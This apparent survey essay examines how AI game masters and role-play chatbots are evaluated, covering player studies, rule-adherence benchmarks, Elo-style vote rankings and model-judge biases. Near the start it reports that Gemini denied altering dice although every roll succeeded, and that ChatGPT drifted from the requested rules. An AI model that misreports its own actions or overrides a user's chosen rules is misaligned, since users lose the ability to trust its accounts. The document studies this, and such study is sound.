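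One session can show that ChatGPT sometimes drifts away from the game a player asked for, but not how often it does so or whether Gemini is usually better. Evans also asked the chatbots to explain themselves. ChatGPT replied that it had put narrative pacing ahead of the rules, and Gemini denied having altered any dice, although all of Evans's rolls had succeeded. Neither answer is good evidence, because a model can write a plausible explanation of its behavior whether or not it is true. A developer can remove doubt about the dice by having ordinary software roll them, as Vanwichelen and Berlaimont did after their models produced inconsistent numbers.

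### How one table judged an AI as it played

In the podcast *Adventure AI*, a group of friends plays short Dungeons and Dragons adventures with a human Dungeon Master and help from ChatGPT. Dodd and Brown analysed transcripts of the preparation, play and final discussion from three seasons, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Dodd labelled what the people and the AI did and how the group reacted, then grouped the labels into themes and discussed them with Brown.

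The AI wrote most of the ideas, edited a few, set the order of events, spoke for characters and described rooms. Only the human DM refereed, chose which of the AI's ideas to use and fixed its game mechanics, such as by limiting a magic staff that the AI had given unlimited uses. The AI never managed the players or their relationships, but the group didn't discuss using it for this, so we can't tell from the podcast whether it would have failed.

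Because the friends talk as they play, their judgments come without a questionnaire interrupting the game. One idea was "stupid and dumb and perfect", which a program that counted negative words would probably misread. Dodd and Brown counted such comments:

| | 2023 season | 2024 season | 2025 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive comments on creativity | 51 | 31 | 32 |
| Negative comments on creativity | 21 | 3 | 5 |
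| Share that were positive | 71% | 91% | 86% |
| Concerns about player agency | 15 | 8 | 0 |

Dodd and Brown suggest that criticism fell because the model improved or the group learned to write better prompts. Positive comments also fell, so part of the change may be that the novelty wore off and people commented less. The hosts also chose to make a show about playing with AI, and a group that disliked the idea would probably have judged the same output more harshly.

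The complaints about agency are mostly about the endings. In the 2023 season, the players reached the last room to fight Alex, who was also the story's villain, and found that rival characters had apparently beaten him already. It was a trick, and Alex woke up and wiped out the party with a challenge the players had almost no chance of surviving. In the 2024 season, they learned at the end that the story had really been about someone else, and one player asked whether that was worse than everybody dying. The AI had written both twists, and the DM had to deal with the players' reactions. Counting friendly comments across a season would miss their disappointment with the climax.

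The study also shows that players can misjudge who contributed what. When a riddle seemed weak, they blamed Alex, although the DM had picked it and used it unchanged. To assess the AI's contribution separately, an evaluator would have to compare what it proposed with what the DM accepted.

### Who should rate, and when

The players know best whether they enjoyed the session, but averaging their ratings can hide one player's bad experience. Suppose the four friends in the bandit session rate the GM 7, 7, 7 and 2 out of 7, and another group rates its GM 6, 6, 6 and 5. Both averages are 5.75, but only the first GM left somebody out. Evaluators should therefore report each player's rating, or at least the lowest one along with the average.

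They can also ask the table as a group. Liapis and Denisova note that most groups already discuss a session afterward, and such a conversation can bring out the reasons behind the players' ratings. The swordsman's player might learn that his friends had no idea he was bored. But he might also keep quiet because his three friends were delighted, so it makes sense to collect private ratings first.

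Experienced game masters notice things that players miss. Evans could check a monster against the rulebook and see that a mystery had no planted clues. But experts also judge by their own taste, and one who loves dungeon crawls may mark down a mystery that other players would enjoy.

*Narrative Adherence in LLM-driven Games* (Jørgensen and Tharmabalan, 2025) describes a third version of ChatRPG, which follows a published adventure and has to steer players who stray from it. Five experienced game masters ranked six ways of doing this. The researchers kept the top three and added flat refusal as a baseline. Twelve people played the adventure, then compared different versions of selected scenes. They preferred consequences within the story, such as guards arresting a character who starts a fire, and rated flat refusal worst.

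Holding the scene constant isolates a single skill, which ratings of whole sessions can't do. But the players compared these versions after finishing the adventure and didn't play on from them. They also never saw humour or the illusion of choice, because the experts had already ruled those out, so this design couldn't show whether players and experts disagree about humour.

The best time to question players depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Questions during play capture fresh reactions but break the immersion that the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Ratings after the session avoid this, but a bad ending can affect how players rate everything before it. Some qualities only show over a campaign, a series of linked sessions that may last for years. The first ChatRPG lost track of its story within a single game, and none of these player studies followed an AI game master through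 a campaign.

These studies also reveal almost nothing about how a GM shares attention among players. ChatRPG and Evans's sessions each had one player. CriticaLLM has a party of characters, but its questionnaire has no question about whether everyone got a turn. A GM that would let the loudest person take over a group can still get top marks from a solo player, who always has its full attention. Counting turns would catch the worst cases, but it would have missed the problem in the bandit session, where the swordsman's player could speak as often as he liked and still never got the fight he came for.

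### Automation and the people at the table

Some players object to using language models as game masters at all. Leonardo Andrade (2026), in *ChatGPT, LLMs, and Automating the Fun Out of Roleplaying*, argues that inventing things together is the point of the hobby. Before his campaign began, he made up one nation and asked each player to invent another, and a reason their character could not go home. Many sessions later, soldiers from his nation attacked the party and let slip a clue about the missing relative who was the reason one character had left home. The fight mattered to the players because they had created what was at stake. Andrade writes that they would not have had this if they had outsourced the process.

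If he is right, a critic can't use the transcript to measure what automation takes away. A language model might invent a nation that reads just as well, but the player would not have made it. A rating after the first session would also miss the loss, because the invention became valuable only later. However, his example is strongest as an argument against players letting an AI invent for them. An AI game master could ask its players for nations and reasons, as he did, but nobody in these studies tested one that does.

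The usual reply is that some people have no group to play with. Evans, who thinks AI is no match for an evening with friends, grants that many who play with chatbots can't or don't want to meet a group. Jørgensen and colleagues designed ChatRPG partly for people who are lonely. Andrade and these developers are comparing the AI with different alternatives. Someone with no group would otherwise not play at all, so even a mediocre GM adds something. When four friends already play together, one of them can run the game, and an AI that takes over that role can make the evening worse even if all its rulings are correct. A study of solo players can't settle whether such a group should use an AI GM.

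## Automated tests of game masters and open-ended worlds

Studies with players are slow and small, so some researchers use software to test game masters instead. Because software can't measure whether a session was enjoyable, they test something it can check, such as whether a ruling follows the rulebook or whether the story reaches its planned ending. These checks find real mistakes, but they can also lower a good game master's score.

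### From single skills to whole games

In *Skill Check*, Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2023) made an early argument for testing a GM's skills separately. They worried that a model's fluent prose would sway players, so they wrote short pass-or-fail tests. In one test, a door is on fire and the GM has said that the player can't use anything from their backpack. The player then takes a bucket of water out of the backpack. The model passes only if it blocks the action and explains why.

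Góngora and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Bard and OpenAssistant on three skills in English and Spanish. They ran five tests per skill on each model in each language, 90 in total, and marked the answers by hand. The models passed 4 of 30 tests on impossible actions, 6 of 30 on remembering where a player had left an object, and 11 of 30 on keeping a map consistent when the player walked somewhere and back. Yet ChatGPT and Bard felt convincingly like real game masters, especially when the player chose from the actions they suggested, so players' ratings might well have missed these faults.

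The object test also fails a GM if anything unrelated appears in the backpack. A GM would fail for having a pickpocket slip a threatening note into it, although many players would enjoy finding the note.

*RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses code for much of its scoring. Models first design a game around a fictional character such as Batman. Each design lists variables, such as how far Batman trusts the player, and events that change them. A program then searches the possible sequences of events and accepts the game only if every event can happen and the player can both win and lose. GPT-4o did best, with 49 valid games out of 100. This check would reject a cooperative storytelling game with no way to lose, however good the story was.

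In the second task, a model runs one of the valid games. In each round, it lists the events, narrates them, offers the player three actions and updates the variables. Code checks the events and the numbers, and the mechanics score is the share of rounds without an error. GPT-4o also rates how interesting the narration is.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest interest rating (0.72 out of 1) but the lowest mechanics score (0.11). It made fewer mistakes about events than any other model but got 31% of the variables wrong, so its low score is mostly due to poor tracking of variables. A developer can leave that to ordinary software, as ChatRPG does with damage in fights. The interest rating is weak evidence too. When people rated 20 of the games, the averages for all eight models fell between 0.80 and 0.86 and hardly correlated with GPT-4o's ratings (r = 0.14).

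RPGBench also leaves out the hardest part of a GM's job, which is responding to players who do something other than the actions offered. Its simulated player always picks one of three offered actions at random. Every game must have a winning and a losing ending, but the simulations stop after ten rounds, before most games have ended, so the benchmark seldom tests whether a GM can bring the story to either ending.

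Other researchers test the part of Dungeons and Dragons that does have a goal. UC San Diego's *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls* describes a simulator in which language models play the game with a rules engine that supplies maps and resources and limits what they can make up. Claude 3.5 Haiku did best of three models, GPT-4 came close and DeepSeek-V3 did worst. ScienceBlog's *What Happens When ChatGPT Rolls the Dungeons & Dragons Dice* reports that the tests so far cover combat, and that the models added taunts and heroic speeches even when these led to tactical blunders. An evaluator who scored only tactics would mark down a GM whose goblin wastes its turn insulting the heroes, even though players could enjoy that more than the rest of the fight.

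### Rulings and endings in D20 Bench

By December 2026, D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters* had scores for nine recent models. Each model ran five scripted adventures and made 48 single-turn rulings, three times each. Code graded everything, without a model judge. The tests run on D20 Adventures, the benchmark maker's game engine, which uses the fifth-edition rules of Dungeons and Dragons.

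In D20 Bench's *Inspire and Thrust*, the model must rule on a player's turn during a warehouse fight. The player has a bard sing a verse to encourage a companion named Branka and then thrust a rapier at a thug. The model receives about 29,000 characters of text containing the scene, the adventure's notes, the character's details and the rules for making rulings. It replies in a fixed format that the game can read. The correct ruling is an attack roll against the thug, plus a bonus action (a small extra action in the same turn) that gives Branka the bard's inspiration. The engine rolls the dice and adds the bonuses, so the model can't make arithmetic errors.

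The rules are clear here, and a GM who forgot the song would annoy the bard's player. But the code also fails any target number other than 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. A GM who set the target at 12 for a jump slightly harder than usual would fail, although few players would mind.

The table converts D20 Bench's percentages into numbers of runs.

| Model | Adventures that reached their ending cleanly (of 15) | Correct rulings (of 144) | Overall score |
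|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 14 | 138 | 95 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13 | 142 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 | 141 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12 | 141 | 89 |
| Qwen4 Max | 11 | 141 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11 | 136 | 84 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 9 | 137 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11 | 112 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 123 | 69 |

Models have become much better at enforcing limits since 2023. Thirteen of the rulings test limits such as fixed prices, impossible feats and equipment the character doesn't own. Six of the nine models got these right in all 39 runs. Seven models got at least 136 of the 144 rulings right, so the rulings no longer distinguish well between the better models.

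The adventures therefore decide most of the ranking. The overall scores fit a formula that weights the adventures and the rulings equally, which makes one adventure run worth almost ten rulings. If Grok 4.7 had finished one run fewer, it would have dropped from first place to third. It was also the slowest model, with a median of 26 seconds per answer compared with 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some groups might prefer the faster model in fourth place to waiting almost half a minute after every move.

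D20 Bench's "Storytelling" score is the share of adventures that reach their ending cleanly, and it ranges from 53% to 93%. Code can detect an ending but not whether the story leading to it was good. In D20 Adventures' *About*, the developer recalls finishing an earlier version of the game that worked completely but "wasn't super fun to play".

The notes for the warehouse scene fix much of what happens in advance. A crash outside ends the fight after the third round at the latest, and all the heroes then run towards the screams. If nobody has opened the lockbox containing the map by then, "a hero snatches it up on the way out", so the GM has to decide what a player's character does. Players might prefer to stay and question the thugs' leader, and if the GM let them, the story could fail to reach the written ending.

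A prepared adventure needs some of this steering, and a run that breaks down halfway is a failure. Since the playthroughs are scripted, no player ever proposes a better ending, so most unfinished runs are probably the GM's fault. But the script also means that the test can't measure whether a GM would abandon the plan when it should. A developer who chose a GM by this score could end up with one that pushes every group to the last scene.

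Using the maker's own engine has a similar effect. The scores show which model works best with this game's prompts, reply format and adventures. That is what D20 Adventures players need to know, but a model that handles the reply format poorly might still be a good GM in plain conversation.

### Talking a game master out of a dice roll

*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a player's arguments sway language models that adjudicate Call of Cthulhu, a role-playing game of horror and investigation. The model reads a description of the situation and a player's statement, then decides whether the action needs a dice roll. Language models wrote the 5,376 test items, and experienced game masters and players reviewed them.

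Each action appears in four wordings. A player might try to climb a wall, claim to be an expert climber, argue that the rough bricks make it easy, or say that they hop over it without mentioning the danger. On average, the 22 models misjudged 3.6% of the plain statements, 9.6% of the claims of expertise, 17.1% of the dubious arguments and 6.8% of the statements that left out the danger. GPT-5.4 misjudged 43.1% of the dubious arguments. In nearly all the mistakes, the models favoured the player by letting an action succeed when it needed a roll.

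The overall failure rate can mislead because 4,608 of the items require a roll and only 768 don't. A program that always required a roll would fail on just 14.3% of the items, which is better than GPT-5.4 (18.2%), DeepSeek-R1 (16.5%) and GPT-4.1 (15.4%). It would still be a poor GM, because players would have to roll even to open an unlocked door. Chen and colleagues report unnecessary rolls separately, and the models rarely required one. But the items that don't need a roll were meant to carry no risk, so they don't show how models handle borderline cases.

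The failure rates also depend heavily on which model wrote the items. The tested models failed on 17.0% of the items written by Gemini 3.5 Flash but 2.1% of those written by GPT-5.4. The results therefore can't predict how often real players would persuade a GM, but they show that the wording of a request can change a ruling.

The skills in the test include searching a room and using a library. If a mystery depends on one letter, a good GM may let the investigators find it without a roll, because a failed roll would leave them stuck. The benchmark would count this as an error if its reviewers had decided that the search needed a roll. Chen and colleagues left out persuasion and other social skills because GMs' rulings on them vary widely with the characters and the pace of the story. Leaving them out makes the answers more reliable, but it removes the rulings in which a GM's judgment matters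 most.

### Keeping to the plot of a film

Whole stories are harder to check than single rulings. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checks them with NCP-Bench, a benchmark built from the synopses of 100 films. For each film, the benchmark lists the facts that are true at the start, the main plot steps and a set of commitments. A commitment can require that something stays true for part of the story, that one event comes before another, or that the player achieves a particular goal.

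One language model acts as the game master (GM), and another plays a character from the film and tries to rush the plot or break its rules. After every GM reply, a third model checks for conflicts, meaning contradicted facts, broken commitments and player actions the GM ignored. The GM may block an action, but it has to acknowledge the attempt and explain what happens. The game ends at the first confirmed conflict. It counts as a success only if the player reaches all the required goals within 100 turns without any conflict.

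GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its games were still free of conflict after 20 turns. This sounds worse than it is. If the chance h of a conflict were the same in every turn, then

(1 − h)²⁰ = 0.42,

which gives h ≈ 4.2%. About 96 of every 100 replies would be fine. Even a GM with a 1% chance of a conflict per turn would fail before the end of a 100-turn game 63% of the time. At a real table, players can point out a mistake and carry on. The six GMs in the main comparison were all language models, so the results don't show how long a person would last.

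A GM can also survive longer by advancing the plot more slowly. GPT-5.2 lasted 33 turns on average but completed only 10% of the plot steps, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted 16 turns and completed 15%. An evaluator who looked only at survival would prefer GPT-5.2.

Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player, and with HiAgent, a system that summarises earlier events to save memory. They ran 100 games in each condition. The last column shows the number of games with an ignored action divided by the total number of turns.

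| GM and player | Average turns | Games with a broken commitment | Games with an ignored action | Ignored actions per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, hostile player | 22.2 | 26 | 13 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, cooperative player | 46.1 | 9 | 18 | 0.4 |
| HiAgent, hostile player | 30.1 | 4 | 38 | 1.3 |

More games with cooperative players than with hostile ones contained an action the GM ignored, but the cooperative games lasted twice as long, and the GM ignored fewer actions per turn in them. Game length is therefore a simpler explanation than the one Ma and colleagues suggest, which is that cooperative players give the GM more to acknowledge. Length does not explain HiAgent's problem, since it ignored about twice as many actions per turn as plain GPT-4o-mini, although it kept to the plot much better. Its summaries may have lost the details of what the player had done.

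Cooperative players didn't reach the planned endings either. In 19 of their games, the GM got to turn 100 without a conflict, but no player had achieved every goal.

A GM who drops the planned ending because the player has found a better one would score lower on NCP-Bench. In *Iron Man*, the hero has to be wounded and captured early on. Ma and colleagues describe a player who uses advanced gadgets to skip the capture, which they call a speedrun. Suppose the GM lets this work and improvises a good story from there. If the capture is a required goal, the game can't count as a success, however much the player enjoyed it. The same would be true for the GM who dropped the fight with the bandit captain if the adventure notes made the fight a goal.

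Ma and colleagues call logical consistency necessary but not sufficient for a compelling story, since a story without contradictions can still be flat. Calling it necessary is fair for most of the facts. If a locked door turns out to be open for no reason, players can no longer plan around what they know. But it is too strong for the plot commitments, because a group can have an excellent evening with a story that departs from the film's plot after ten minutes.

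### What such tests are good for

Automated tests check for faults that players complain about. A test like those in *Skill Check* would have exposed the first ChatRPG's trouble with lost items before anyone played it. The tests can also catch faults that players miss. A player who doesn't know the rules well can't tell that a spell should have failed, and one who enjoys the prose may not notice that a dead character has come back.

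They are also cheap. The models in D20 Bench cost between 0.1 and 10 cents per player action, so at one action each, running all 48 rulings three times would cost between about 15 cents and $15. A developer can repeat them after every change to the game or new model release, whereas a study with twelve players takes weeks to organise and may be out of date when it appears. Every GM also faces the same situation, which never happens with human groups. Running each ruling three times shows whether a GM is consistent, which a single session can't show.

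NCP-Bench's fact checks still involve judgment, because a language model decides what counts as a contradiction. The judgments seem mostly sound. Experts who reviewed 100 of the results for GPT-4o-mini disputed only four, all borderline cases about changed facts. But the choice of checking model matters for rare outcomes. GPT-4o-mini got through five of 100 games without a conflict when judged by two of the three checking models, but none when judged by the strictest.

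Evaluators can use many of these checks without setting a goal for the story. They could keep NCP-Bench's checks for contradicted facts and ignored actions, drop the required goals, and let the game continue after a mistake so they can count mistakes per turn. The GM in the bandit session would then lose points for forgetting the brother's name, but not for abandoning the fight. These checks would still not detect the disappointment of the swordsman's player, because a GM can disappoint a player without contradicting or ignoring him.

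## Role-play ranked by human votes and by model judges

In conversational role-play, a person chats with a language model that speaks as a character, usually with no rulebook, dice or planned ending. Such a chat has few rulings that code can check, so evaluators often compare two models through pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two replies or two dialogues and picks the better one. The judge can be a person or a model judge, a language model that scores the output of other models.

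Two raters who think equally well of a reply may score it 5 and 7 on a Likert item. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem, but a vote doesn't show how much better the winner was, or whether both replies were bad.

### From votes to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model turns votes into a ranking. It gives each competitor a positive strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

If A is twice as strong as B, A wins two votes out of three. If B is also twice as strong as C, the model predicts that A will beat C four times out of five, even if nobody has compared them. Evaluators can therefore rank many competitors without testing every pair equally often.

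A program fits the ratings by adjusting the competitors' strengths until the actual votes are as probable as possible, which it measures by multiplying the votes' predicted probabilities together. At that point, each competitor's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If A and B are the only competitors and A has won 59 of 100 votes, the fitted strengths are in the ratio 59 to 41. Some voters can't decide, so Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* codes a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1.

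Evaluators usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A rating R is 400 × log₁₀ s plus a constant, so

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

*RP-Bench*, a small independent benchmark of role-play, rates eleven models by votes on single replies. The ratings range from 1472 to 1534. The predicted vote share depends only on the gap between two ratings. A gap of 62 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−62/400)) ≈ 0.59, so voters should prefer the top model to the bottom one about 59% of the time.

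A different set of votes would give different ratings. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of ratings that fit the votes reasonably well, if the rating model's assumptions hold. In RP-Bench, the intervals are about 260 points wide, roughly 1404 to 1664 for the top model and 1342 to 1602 for the bottom one, so they overlap by almost 200 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap could be anywhere from −122 to 246 points, so the top model might be the worse of the two. It would win between 33% and 80% of votes against the bottom model.

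The number of votes doesn't fully explain such wide intervals. In a plain Bradley-Terry fit, 1,857 independent votes spread evenly over eleven models would give intervals of about 75 points. RP-Bench uses a Bayesian version, which starts from an assumption about how the ratings are spread, and this may widen the intervals. But even with the narrower intervals, the top four models would be too close to rank, because their ratings are within 17 points of one another.

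### When voters want different things

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all competitors lie on one scale of quality and that voters' tastes stay the same. Suppose half the voters want fights and pick model A 90% of the time, while the other half want slow conversation and pick model B 90% of the time. Each model wins half the votes, so both get the same rating, as would two models that nobody can tell apart. If three quarters of the voters later want fights, model A wins 70% of the votes and leads by 147 rating points, although neither model has changed.

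Three groups of voters can produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of strengths fits these results. The model gives all three equal strength and predicts an even split in every comparison.

Evaluators can look for such divisions by fitting separate ratings for different groups of voters or types of scene. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) goes further and evaluates models separately for each of five people, who rated their satisfaction with the replies over 5,133 turns of their own role-play conversations. For each person, the researchers trained a simulator to chat like them and had a model write a personal scoring guide. Sixteen models then role-played with the simulators, and GPT-5.5 scored the conversations using the guides.

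No model came first for all five people. Qwen3-Max came first for one person and 13th for another. To check the guides, the researchers took pairs of replies that a person had rated differently and tested whether GPT-5.5 put them in the same order as the person. It did so 61% of the time with the personal guides and about half the time with a general one, which is no better than guessing.

The guides were much more accurate for some people than for others. Qwen3-Max ranked first for one person, but that person's guide got only 54% of the pairs right, and the model's lead was just 0.02 points out of 5. It ranked 13th for another person, whose guide got 74% right. The 13th-place result is therefore more credible than the first-place one.

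### One reply or a whole dialogue

RP-Bench also collected 434 votes in which people read two whole dialogues of twelve turns each and chose one. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the models' dialogues out of 5. The table covers the eleven models included in both votes.

| Model | Rating from votes on single replies | Rating from votes on whole dialogues | Model judge's score for whole dialogues | Average words per reply |
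|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 1534 | 1519 | 4.29 | 350 |
| Mistral Small Creative | 1534 | 1536 | 4.22 | 439 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1529 | 1372 | 4.14 | 141 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1517 | 1487 | 4.19 | 137 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1514 | 1437 | 4.34 | 261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1513 | 1550 | 4.42 | 314 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 1493 | 1411 | 3.98 | 229 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1492 | 1491 | 4.38 | 178 |
| GLM 4.7 | 1490 | 1508 | 4.37 | 222 |
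| Llama 4 Maverick | 1483 | 1483 | 3.96 | 172 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1472 | 1552 | 4.34 | 212 |

GPT-4.1 came last on single replies but first of these eleven on whole dialogues, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from third to last. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.13. According to RP-Bench, this is because a single reply shows how engaging a model is at first glance, while a dialogue shows whether it can sustain a scene. This is plausible, since a striking phrase that impresses a reader at first may annoy them when it is repeated.

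Much of the apparent conflict between people and the model judge in RP-Bench may reflect the difference between judging one reply and judging twelve turns. RP-Bench reports that votes on single replies had correlations between −0.31 and −0.07 with the scores from its model-judge methods, and concludes that people notice something the judges can't. But the main judge scores were for whole dialogues. When people also voted on whole dialogues, the correlation with the judge's average score was +0.495 across 20 models. For the eleven models in the table, the judge's scores have a correlation of −0.14 with the votes on single replies and about +0.60 with the votes on dialogues.

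Eleven models are too few to confirm this. The correlation of −0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.5, and the difference between −0.14 and +0.60 could be due to chance. There were also fewer than three dialogue votes for each pair of models that voters compared. Claude Opus 4.7 came first of the 20 models, but its interval (1416 to 1847) overlaps with that of Gemini 2.5 Flash in last place (1194 to 1546). All the dialogues came from 20 adversarial scenarios, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary play.

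Reply length could explain part of the agreement between the judge and the voters. Across the 20 models, average words per reply correlates at about 0.59 with the dialogue votes, which makes it a slightly better predictor of the votes than the model judge. Length also correlates at about 0.46 with the judge's scores. Voters and the judge may both favor long replies, or the better models may write more.

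### Ratings and votes over successive turns

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) tracked response quality through one long conversation. The conversation came from a negotiation training game in which a character speaks 23 times after the greeting. For each turn, participants compared the line from the game's human-written script with one from a small language model the researchers had fine-tuned for such scenarios. Each of the 38 participants covered about half the turns, first choosing the line that fitted better and later rating both.

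In ratings of overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5, the model's replies fell behind the human-written ones by a further 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.6 points over the dialogue. The votes showed no significant trend. Participants preferred the human-written line in most turns, but the model's share of the votes varied widely, from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19.

A slow decline is hard to detect in these votes, because each vote share came from only about 19 people and a narrow win counts the same as a clear one. An evaluator who collected only votes on single turns might conclude that the quality of the model's role-play did not decline much.

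The design may also have exaggerated the decline. The player's lines were scripted and never responded to the model, so the model had to fit into a conversation built around another writer's replies. Zhu and colleagues measured a related effect by having four models continue the same conversations after good or poor earlier replies. Compared with the original replies, the good ones raised the models' scores by about 0.21 points out of 5, and the poor ones lowered them by about 0.13.

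### Where model judges go wrong

RP-Bench ran 168 model-judged comparisons twice, swapping the order of the two candidates. The verdict changed in 64% of the pairs. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict in about half the pairs, and one that always chose the first candidate would change it in all of them. The 64% rate therefore shows position bias, meaning the order affected the judge's choice. Some of the changes may have involved pairs so similar that the choice hardly mattered, but a single run doesn't show which verdicts are stable.

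*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues with showing that, as a judge, GPT-4 agreed strongly with people but was biased by the position and length of answers and favored its own. According to Arena, which released the data, GPT-4 and people agreed on over 80% of comparisons between chatbots' answers to 80 questions, about as often as people agreed with each other. Judging a character is a different task, and *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that existing reward models, which score replies to guide training, do much worse at predicting people's preferences in role-play.

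It is hard to tell from RP-Bench whether the model judge favors related models. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, gave its two highest scores to Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6, but people voting on dialogues also ranked those two models first and second.

The scoring method can matter as much as the judge. RP-Bench also used a stricter method that starts each session at 100 points and deducts for flaws. These scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with the judge's ordinary scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third on the ordinary scores but was second from last on the strict ones, with an average of 19.4 over eight sessions. Its median was 46.5, but one session at −177 pulled the average down.

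Work on written stories suggests that model judges do better on narrow questions than on matters of taste. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model judge checked features such as genre, tone and whether a story followed its prompt. It agreed with people 89.9% of the time, while people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could predict which of two stories people preferred, and the best ready-made judge was right 73% of the time.

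*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports a worse failure with 200 short stories. People rated the creativity of human and AI stories almost the same, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5, so its scores could not show which AI stories were more creative. The study tested only one judge, an open-source model, and others may give lower scores.

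Model judges can be useful for comparing systems even when they are unreliable on individual works. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that model judges agree closely with people when ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. Averaging over many stories cancels out random errors, but not a bias that consistently favours the same system.

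A judge's reported agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' ratings agreed well with one another (0.62), so they weren't answering at random. They seem to have valued different things than the experts did, and voters on a role-play site could differ from professional writers in the same way.

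### Can a judge tell who is speaking?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, argue that a judge can't assess how well a model plays a character unless it can recognise characters from what they say. In most test items, a judge reads a line from a known character and the reply to it, then chooses which of four candidates gave the reply. The dialogues come from novels, screenplays and educational videos.

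The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 68.8% right, while people got 90.8% on a smaller set. In one example, Harry Potter silently wonders why Ron doesn't understand, and the reply addresses Harry by name. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Hermione as the speaker because the measured tone suited her better, missing the clue that Harry was talking to Ron.

These percentages overstate how often models confuse characters, because Zhou and colleagues kept only about a quarter of their original items after removing those on which another model had been more than 50% confident in the right answer. They also tested people only on items that a strong model had got wrong, which makes the human result more impressive. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The best of them nearly always had the right character among their top two choices.

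A judge of role-play usually sees the speakers' names, so it may not need to work out who is speaking to follow a scene. Errors in identifying speakers matter more when it judges whether a line suits its character. A judge that attributed Ron's line to Hermione because it sounded measured might also mark down a model for writing a measured line for Ron, even though the original author wrote one for him.

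### Readers and partners

Someone who votes after reading a transcript may miss how the players felt about the game. A reader of the bandit session, for example, might give the game master top marks without noticing that the swordsman's player was disappointed.

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) compared users' and outside readers' ratings of ordinary conversations with chatbots. Users rated 314 of their own chats, and three outside readers each rated 96 of these as if they had been the user. One user, who talked about being excited to move out west, gave the chat 1 out of 5 for preference, while the readers gave it an average of 3.67.

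Users liked a chat more when they felt the chatbot's style resembled their own (correlations of 0.67 to 0.75). But their sense of similarity was not clearly related to the readers' judgments of it. The readers agreed only weakly with each other, so noise in their ratings may hide some of the relation. Even so, an evaluator who replaced the users with readers would have missed much of what the users felt.

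Model judges that read transcripts have the same problem. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven people held 200 conversations with chatbots, many on emotional topics. At each turn, they compared the chatbot's original reply, a second reply based on their feedback and one they had drafted themselves. Eleven models then tried to predict these preferences. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, was right in 64.6% of the comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Five models' rankings were, on average, slightly negatively correlated with people's. One possible reason is that people liked their own drafts while the models favoured more polished prose.

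Outside readers may also struggle to judge qualities separately. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* that when outsiders rated transcripts of recommendation chatbots, their scores for many of the qualities reflected one general impression. Separate reader scores for empathy, consistency and engagement may therefore contain less information than they seem to.

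Partners also have limits as judges. They know how the conversation felt but not what another model would have said, and they can misjudge a partner's honesty, as people did in Diplomacy. Readers can compare two dialogues side by side and notice errors, such as a character forgetting her own name. Evaluators should therefore ask partners whether they enjoyed the conversation and got the scene they wanted, and ask readers to look for contradictions and compare the writing.

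### Practical safeguards

Evaluators should run every model-judged comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. They can record the rest as ties and publish the number of ties. In RP-Bench's test, this would leave about 60 firm verdicts out of 168, which better reflects how often the judge could distinguish the candidates. Human voters should see the candidates in random order, since order can affect their votes too.

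To compare models for long role-play, human voters and model judges both need to rate whole sessions in which each model has built its own history. If one group rates single replies and the other rates full sessions, nobody can tell whether they disagree about quality or are just rating different things. RoleCall Studios' *First impressions* describes PlotPoints, a role-play benchmark that separates votes on single replies from votes on full sessions. It also treats judges' findings and human preferences as separate signals.

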